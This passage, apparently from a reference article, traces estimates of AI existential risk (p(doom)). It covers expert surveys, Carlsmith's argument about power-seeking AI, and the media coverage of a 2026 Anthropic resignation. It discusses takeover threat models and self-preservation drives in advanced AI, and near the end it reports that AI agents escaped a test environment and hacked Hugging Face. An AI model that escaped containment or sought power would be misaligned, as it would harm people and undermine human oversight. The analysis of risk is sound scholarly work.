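| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and attendees supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Weighting the rows by number of replies gives roughly 22% for the conference-goers and 7% for everyone else. If each of the four groups had counted equally, the total would have been 14%.

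Interest in AGI seems to explain this gap better than Müller and Bostrom's distinction between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. They note that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences did technical work, and people who travel to a conference about the impacts and risks of AGI have probably already decided that the subject matters.

They also recovered a much older poll. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. They answered in words rather than percentages, so we can't tell whether "substantial" meant 5% or 50%.

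### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed far more researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out extremely badly (McAleese 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known round, which took place in October 2023. The researchers collected the names of everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues. They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. They kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong opinions about risk. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

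Three of the questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers varied the cause and the date, and each respondent saw only one version. A separate question repeated the five outcomes from Müller and Bostrom's survey but redefined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

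| Wording in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

#### How wording moved the answer

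Losing control of AI is only one way that future AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability in the table can't be higher than the first. Yet the median answer to the second question is twice as high. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, and with samples this large, a gap of 3.2 points between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. This looks like the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland, when they judged a more specific story to be more likely.

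Adding a deadline changed the answers much less. Limiting the question to the next 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Either respondents expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or many of them would have answered 5% whatever the deadline.

The mean in the last row is little more than half that in the first, although two differences in the question should have pushed it up. The question assumes that HLMI exists, and "extremely bad" could include things other than extinction or disempowerment. Respondents had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad futures, which probably made them think harder about the good ones. Even so, 38% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 41–51% on the other three questions.

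These effects are small compared with one that Grace and colleagues mention from a related study of college graduates. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower numbers when they first saw example odds for other very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but someone choosing between 1% and 5% on a survey form probably doesn't have a settled opinion about which is right.

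#### Why the mean was three times the median

For the 100-year question the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. A small invented sample shows how this can happen. Suppose nine researchers answer

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 70%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 130, divided by nine, or 14.4%. The researcher who said 70% contributes 7.8 of those points, more than the other eight combined. If that person had said 95%, the mean would rise to 17.2% and the median would stay at 5%. An optimist's answer can't offset one this high, because the lowest possible answer is 0%.

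The real answers had a similar distribution. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the first wording ranged from 0% to 70%.

The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean gives every researcher's probability equal weight, so it also reflects how high the more worried researchers' estimates are. "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction" is a poor summary in either case, because the outcome also included disempowerment and the researchers disagreed so much.

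#### Who answered, and what they were worried about

Only 15% of the people invited responded, so the views of the rest could in principle change the result a great deal. If all of them thought the risk was zero, the mean for the first wording would fall from 16.2% to about 2.4%. That is an extreme assumption, and Grace and colleagues looked for differences between respondents and non-respondents without finding any large effect. Participants who had thought more about AI risk did seem to give higher numbers, perhaps because thinking about the risk makes people worry, or because worried people think about it more.

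Critics also objected to the choice of subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites the complaint that speculation about the future distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This is a fair complaint about the headlines but less so about the questionnaire, which also covered eleven nearer-term or more ordinary dangers. False information, including deepfakes, ranked highest, and 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality.

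Between 2022 and 2023, the respondents' combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Their estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment hardly changed. For the first wording, the median was 5% in both years, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Perhaps the respondents didn't think that having less time to prepare increased the danger, or perhaps they hadn't connected their answers to the two questions.

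### Why the experts disagree

A survey of probabilities shows how much experts disagree, but not why. To investigate why, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people in AI how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one regarded AI as a tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other thought that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that catastrophic risks deserve researchers' attention.

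The two sides overlap more than this suggests. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% but often hears estimates of 50% could reasonably agree with both.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It is unclear how many respondents had heard of this idea. Field gives 21% in the abstract, but the table of results implies at least 37%, because 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it.

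People who find the whole idea far-fetched have little reason to learn its vocabulary, so the link between knowledge and concern doesn't show that reading about AI safety would persuade sceptics. The sample is also weak. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Only about ten respondents worked in AI safety, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

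### Surveys from 2026

Several groups have answered similar questions since then, and their estimates depend heavily on who was asked. In February 2026, 59 people at a small summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. The 19% figure from Oxford in 2008 also covered all causes, but it was for extinction alone, so we can't tell whether people in these circles have become more pessimistic. One attendee in 2026 put the chance of extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

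Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the first AI Impacts wording, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers several reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to come, the question had an extra condition about AI being "unimpeded", people picked a range instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey. The self-selection alone would make the 50.5% useless as a guide to public opinion.

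Experts asked about a shorter period named other dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%.

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the question in its first AI Impacts wording. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human researchers gave. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end.

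The models learned from human writing, which includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. It would be a mistake to treat them as 241 new expert opinions, and averaging them with the human surveys may count the same researchers twice.

### Ord's one in ten

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord drew on his own study of many separate dangers to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at one in ten. He put the chance from all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century, so he thought AI was roughly a thousand times as dangerous.

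Ord's one-in-ten estimate already assumes a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe. McAleese describes it as conditional on that effort and thinks the risk would probably be far higher without it. Citing the estimate as a reason to relax is therefore a mistake, because if people relaxed, its assumption would be false.

McAleese sketched how such an effort might bring the risk down. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on controlling AI would lower that risk by about one percentage point. On those numbers, the risk would be 42% if superintelligence arrived in 2030 and Ord's 10% if it arrived in 2062. Both are rough guesses, and McAleese chose 50% partly because it lay between 10% and 90%. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that a p(doom) can depend on when someone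 expects superintelligence, even if the question doesn't mention a date.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke a single route to catastrophe into steps. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power works in the real world and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. He argued that systems with the wrong objectives might try to gain power because it would help them achieve almost any goal.

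His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
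| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514,

or about 5%. Multiplying is correct here even though the premises aren't independent, because the probabilities are conditional. The calculation would be wrong if Carlsmith had estimated each premise separately, without assuming the earlier ones.

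Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. The 80% reflects how useful it is for an AI system to be able to plan, and the other 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialised programs do the job just as well. He chose only 40% for premise 3 because testing should reveal many faults, and companies have reasons not to release a product that might turn on them. For premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings but doubted that every company and country would heed them. He chose 40% for premise 5 because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the 95%.

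The table can also be used to calculate conditional estimates. Someone who is certain that the systems will be possible in time, but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, would divide 5.1% by 0.65 and get 7.9%. Someone who is certain of the first three premises would multiply the remaining figures, 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, and get about 25%. A person who agrees with Carlsmith could therefore go from 5% to 25% as events confirmed the first three premises.

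#### Small changes to each premise

Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Suppose one reader finds Carlsmith slightly too optimistic and adds ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises, while another finds him slightly too pessimistic and subtracts ten. Both leave the last premise at 95%.

- Ten points higher: 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 12.0%
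- Ten points lower: 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 1.8%

The two readers differ by only twenty points on any premise, but one's probability of catastrophe is more than six times the other's. Adding ten points to a premise raises the product proportionally more when the premise's starting probability is low. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising premise 2 from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

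When Carlsmith put his low and high estimates into every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall figure was now above 10%. The ten-point increases above would have been enough to double his p(doom), though a doubling sounds like a dramatic change of mind.

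#### Do many premises make the answer too small?

Yudkowsky has called this kind of calculation the "multiple stage fallacy". You can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Someone who gives each step 90% will end up at 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty, even if every step is practically certain.

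People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later steps. If researchers in 2060 still found safe systems much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use, we would have learned that decades of safety research had not been enough, and perhaps that companies were willing to take risks. Both discoveries should raise the probability of the next steps, so an estimate based on how the world looks today may be too low.

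There is also the chance that the catastrophe happens by another path. One of Kruel's respondents had already run into this problem. The respondent multiplied six rough factors,

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.000045,

and got 0.0045%, about a thousandth of Carlsmith's later figure. But those factors described "a fairly narrow scenario", as the respondent acknowledged, so the product was only a minimum for the probability of extinction.

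Carlsmith discussed all three problems himself. He accepted that his 5% was strictly a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because the catastrophe could still happen if one of his premises failed. For example, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He answered the objection about the number of steps by saying that some events require many things to happen, and that an argument with fewer premises may just leave those requirements unstated.

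As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, very close to the original. He thought this did little to rule out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would be to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

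The objection also applies to pessimists. Suppose someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 85% chance. Survival then has a probability of 0.85 to the sixth power, or about 38%, so p(doom) is about 62%. Reluctance to say 99% for any step lowers the product, which makes doom look unlikely in Carlsmith's list and survival look unlikely in this one. A long list of steps is therefore most useful for finding where two people disagree, and the product deserves less trust than the estimates for each step.

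Carlsmith had two further doubts that rearranging the premises could not remove. The whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that specific visions of the future generally turn out wrong. The people he talked to most about AI risk were also heavily selected for being worried about it, an effect Tyler had described a decade earlier. Carlsmith tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities but had no exact way to do so.

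### Paying for a better number

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially shift its views on AI. Its starting estimate was a 15% chance that loss of control over AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, assuming somebody built AGI by 2070. FTX went bankrupt in November, which ended the contest. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. The judges could reward essays only for changing their minds, because nobody knew the right answer.

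## How did the term spread beyond the forums?

At the start of 2022, few people outside AI research and a handful of online forums had reason to know the term p(doom). Journalists began explaining it to general readers in the summer of 2023, and politicians and podcast hosts soon started using it.

### "Death With Dignity"

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and that people should therefore help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Some readers took the post for a joke because of the date, but a later comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, explained that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. Yudkowsky had said much the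 same in November 2021. When somebody asked what he would have researchers work on, he replied that his first thought was "I don't know" and that the situation looked "incredibly grim".

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, the kind of scale he had recommended for beliefs in 2008. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 67% adds one bit, and so does raising it from 0.001% to 0.002%, although the first change is about 17,000 times as large in percentage points. Yudkowsky joked about a project that doubled the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". With this scale, someone who thinks doom is nearly certain can still tell useful work from useless work.

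The scale makes less practical difference than it seems to. Anything that raises the odds of survival also raises the probability, so if you know what two projects would achieve, the same one comes out ahead on both measures. The rankings can differ only when you are unsure of the effects and have to average over several possibilities. For most readers, the scale mainly changed how a small improvement felt.

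Many readers didn't feel better. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, accepted for the sake of argument that survival was unlikely and that the goal should be to maximise its log odds. (A card player's "outs" are the cards still to come that could win the game.) But the reply's author found the idea of dying with dignity demotivating and depressing, and therefore a poor way to achieve that goal. Another reader, whom the post had brought to tears, asked for help coping with the belief that humanity was doomed.

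Forum members no longer needed to explain p(doom) to each other. The commenter who wrote about the April Fools' jokes also objected that "believing p(doom) is high isn't a strategy", without defining the term or mentioning that AI was the cause. Tyler had used p(doom) in 2009 for an estimate he thought other people set too high, but people close to MIRI were now using it for what MIRI's own leaders believed.

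### Newspapers explain the term, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that Hinton then put the odds of a catastrophe at 10–20%. That range is better documented from his session with METR in June 2024, so Lichtenberg may have mistakenly dated a later estimate to 2023.

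Christiano's podcast estimates reached the general press the same week. On 3 May, *The Independent* put a 50% chance of "doom" in its headline. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) used his lower figure, which was for an AI takeover.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning of that spring, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. The statement gave no probability, so anyone who thought the risk was worth serious effort could sign it, whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. Wikipedia's table now lists Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, at more than 80% and Altman at ">0%", so a statement that included a probability would have lost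 one of their signatures.

In July, two outlets explained p(doom) to people who had probably never seen the term. Clint Rainey's article in the American business magazine *Fast Company*, published on 12 July, called it "AI's latest apocalypse metric" and offered to show readers how to calculate their score. Two days later, ABC News in Australia described it as a dark in-joke. "Metric" and "score" suggest a measurement, while "in-joke" suggests that nobody takes the number too seriously. Both descriptions had some basis, because people who used the term disagreed about how seriously to take it.

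The term became business news in the autumn. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and put Emmett Shear in charge for a few days. Shear had given a p(doom) of 5–50%, which reporters could cite in their coverage. On 6 December, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", though the metric was fourteen years old and new only to most of his readers. Journalists had also started giving their own estimates. Wikipedia's table lists Roose at 5–15% and Casey Newton, his co-host on the podcast *Hard Fork*, at 5%.

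Objections from inside the community followed within weeks. On New Year's Day 2024, Isaac King published a LessWrong post called "Stop talking about p(doom)".

### Regulators, senators and a rock band

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave *Hard Fork* a p(doom) of about 15% in November 2023 and presented it as an optimist's answer. Her figure was three times the median answer from AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey the month before, though the survey's question was more carefully worded. Khan's agency dealt with monopolies and consumer fraud, and her job didn't require an opinion on extinction. Her answer shows how far the question had spread, but it is weak evidence about the risk.

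Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, held a series of closed meetings on AI that autumn. The meeting on 6 December, the day Roose's article appeared, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The subject had therefore reached senators, though the title isn't evidence that any of them used the term "p(doom)".

In March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, asked Elon Musk how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes Musk's answer as "20% likely, maybe 10%". When Cruz asked over what period, Musk said five to ten years. Cruz never used the term p(doom), but he specified the outcome and got a time frame, which most interviewers had not done.

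By then p(doom) had also entered popular culture. *The Spectator* published "Are we ready for P(doom)?" in March 2024. A week later *The New Yorker* published "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", Andrew Marantz's profile of the AI safety scene in Berkeley, where people asked each other for their p(doom) much as others ask about jobs. Later that year the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records. The television writer Jesse Armstrong used the term in his May 2025 film *Mountainhead*, about four technology billionaires who gather at a mountain retreat while AI-generated videos cause violence around the world.

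The meaning still varied. In April 2024, TechRadar defined p(doom) as the chance that AI takes over the planet or destroys us, for instance by making a biological weapon or starting a nuclear war. The AI does the damage in each of these cases, whereas ABC's definition had also included people deliberately using AI against others.

Podcasts probably did more than films or record labels to make p(doom) a routine question. Shapira's show *Doom Debates* is the source for the figures in Wikipedia's table for Vitalik Buterin, the mathematician Andrew Critch, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and the live streamer Destiny. Lex Fridman, whose interviews reach a much larger audience, put his own p(doom) at about 10% in a June 2025 conversation with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google.

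Some of the people most worried about AI disliked how casually others exchanged p(doom) estimates. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains of people "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" as though they were discussing a science fiction story. It argues that even a 5% chance of everyone dying should cause extreme alarm, and that people lost sight of this once they got used to exchanging numbers.

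### Amodei's 25%

On 17 September 2025, Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He was running one of the companies that might cause such an outcome, and he was speaking at an event in Washington where much of the audience worked in or around government.

His position had changed little. In 2023 he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%, and the new number was the top of that range. He may have become more worried, or he may have picked one end of the range because a single number is easier to say on stage. He set no deadline on either occasion, and neither figure was for extinction. Even so, the web address of Axios's report on the remark includes "p-doom-25-percent", and the number appeared in the public lists beside estimates of extinction.

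The statement attracted attention, but nothing like what happened a year later.

### Coxon and Hubinger, September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic in July. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself.

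His most quoted claim was that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He attached no probability to this claim, which described what his colleagues believed. He added that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he didn't accuse either company of faking its safety work. He thought the work was inadequate under the pressure of competition. He was optimistic that the American companies could agree to slow down together, but thought preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

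A few hours later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought the company was doing its best but did not yet have a "plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

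The published copies of Hubinger's post differ only in small details. Stanciuc has a semicolon after "here", while Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, has a dash. One Fortune report (2026) has "greater than 10 percent" in place of ">10%". The date depends on the time zone. The journalist Yashar Ali described Hubinger's post on Substack at 04:24 GMT on 9 September, when it was still the evening of 8 September in California (Ali, 2026).

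Journalists added the term "p(doom)" when they explained the story. It does not appear in Coxon's thread or in the widely quoted sentences from Hubinger. Axios described "an esoteric debate over 'p(doom)'" that had suddenly become a question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Scribner answered the question "What is p(doom) exactly?" for readers who had not followed the previous three years of discussion.

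Others inside the companies backed Coxon. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was a time for "extreme caution". Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. He gave no numbers this time, unlike in 2023, when journalists had struggled with them.

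Axios explained the public's shock at p(doom) estimates by comparing them to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't yet know how to make it safe. Among researchers, a 10% p(doom) can mean that they are very uncertain about a technology without precedent.

### How the coverage changed the claims

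Several well-known statements were now in circulation together, and they were easy to mix up.

| Speaker | Outcome | Probability | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2025 | Robots annihilate humanity | 10–20% | 2030–2035 |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | no date |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | none | end of the decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | more than 10% | 2036 |

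The most common error was to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, does this and credits the result to Coxon, who hadn't given a probability. Chen's list of key points, just below the headline, states both claims correctly. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) also quotes Hubinger correctly, but his opening summary puts the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade". Shendruk had shortened the deadline in the same way, which more than doubles the risk per year.

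Some outlets misreported Hubinger's job. *Shut It Down*, from the South African outlet Briefly, called him a former Anthropic researcher, although the point of his post was that he still worked there. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) called him Coxon's "boss" and the company's "safety chief", but he ran one research team, and Coxon worked in pretraining. The first mistake makes Hubinger's statement less remarkable, while the second makes it sound like company policy.

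Others changed the strength of the claim. Scribner opens by saying that researchers acknowledge a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would cover even a one-in-a-billion chance. Newport's title turns an estimate into a threat. The subheading in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compares the risk with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs, which at least gives its readers a reference point.

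People also sometimes dropped the "could" from Coxon's warning. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) worried that people would repeat the warning as a date for extinction. Someone who gives an event only a 1% chance of happening by 2030 can honestly say that it could happen by then. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, argues against the claim that AI will certainly kill everyone. He was replying to a television interview in which Coxon had said only that humanity might not be here in five years, but he considers such scenarios absurd and would presumably have rejected the weaker claim too.

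Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complained that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, but credited Hubinger with the clarity of "kill all humans". Lambert thought the chance of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure were worth debating.

### How far it spread

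The first message of Coxon's thread had more than 110 million views on X by 9 September and 169 million by the morning of the 13th. For comparison, Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, when Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, when he warned that "the world is in peril", drew about a million views.

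Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), summarizing an Associated Press report, describes the posts as "seen by 100 million people", but X's view counts can include the same person several times. According to paddo, the first message also had 790,000 likes. An account can like a post only once, so at least that many accounts saw it, and the number of people who saw it is somewhere between 790,000 and 169 million.

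The views also don't show how many people learned the term, because the message viewed doesn't contain it. There seems to be no reliable published count of posts, searches or news articles using "p(doom)" from 2022 to 2026. Such a count would be hard to produce because writers variously use "p(doom)", "P(doom)" and "p-doom", search engines that ignore brackets would confuse the term with other things, and some results since 2024 would be about a record label. The dated articles show when particular audiences could first have seen the term, but not how many people then used it.

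There are two groups of explanations for why news of this resignation spread further than news of earlier ones, and one concerns the public mood. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Another article in Fortune (2026) suggests this gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue. Lichtenberg adds growing anger over data centres. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on ground that was damp at the time but had since dried out.

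The other explanations are about the event itself. In paddo's view, the thread spread because senior colleagues confirmed it. It also got help from the *Wall Street Journal*, which published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and from three accounts that cover AI policy, which shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert thinks Coxon probably told advocacy groups beforehand, which he considers normal practice, and he doubts that anyone involved expected the thread to spread so far.

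The obvious comparison is with Sharma, who left the same company seven months earlier. Sharma resigned before the Hugging Face attack and when opposition to data centres was only just becoming the majority view, and no head of a research team replied with a number. All three circumstances had changed by September, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The number of views Coxon had before Hubinger replied would help, but nobody seems to have published it.

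Lichtenberg also describes a process that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so the 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon's warning was more accurate than Sharma's.

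### The call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had two main concerns: AI was starting to speed up its own development, including at Anthropic, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of AI agents could do. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) highlighted his warning that such groups might take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman and Musk soon agreed with him, and the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

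Pressure on the industry to change its policy had been building since before the resignation. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Coxon's thread may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its argument.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They still disagreed about what to do. Coxon had suggested a possible temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. People who agree that AI could kill everyone can still disagree about how likely that is, and someone who puts the chance at 60% has a much stronger reason to want a ban than someone who puts it at 11%. So paddo went too far in saying their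 disagreement showed that the argument had never been about the danger, only about who should be in control. Coxon never gave a number to compare with Amodei's.

Politicians reacted to the thread within about two days. Cruz, who had heard Musk's 20% estimate a year and a half earlier, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on legislation to pause AI development, arranged a briefing for other senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

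Many people suspected that the warnings were marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a price that Axios thought could value it at $2 trillion, and saying that its product might end the world could persuade investors that the product was powerful. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good answer for Coxon, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed. Hubinger's defence is that he also said Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which would be an odd way to attract investors.

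Other critics questioned Coxon's experience. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Marcus, who agreed with Coxon about much less than Amodei did, defended him on this. Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI, so he could describe what people there commonly thought, but judging whether they were right was partly outside his expertise.

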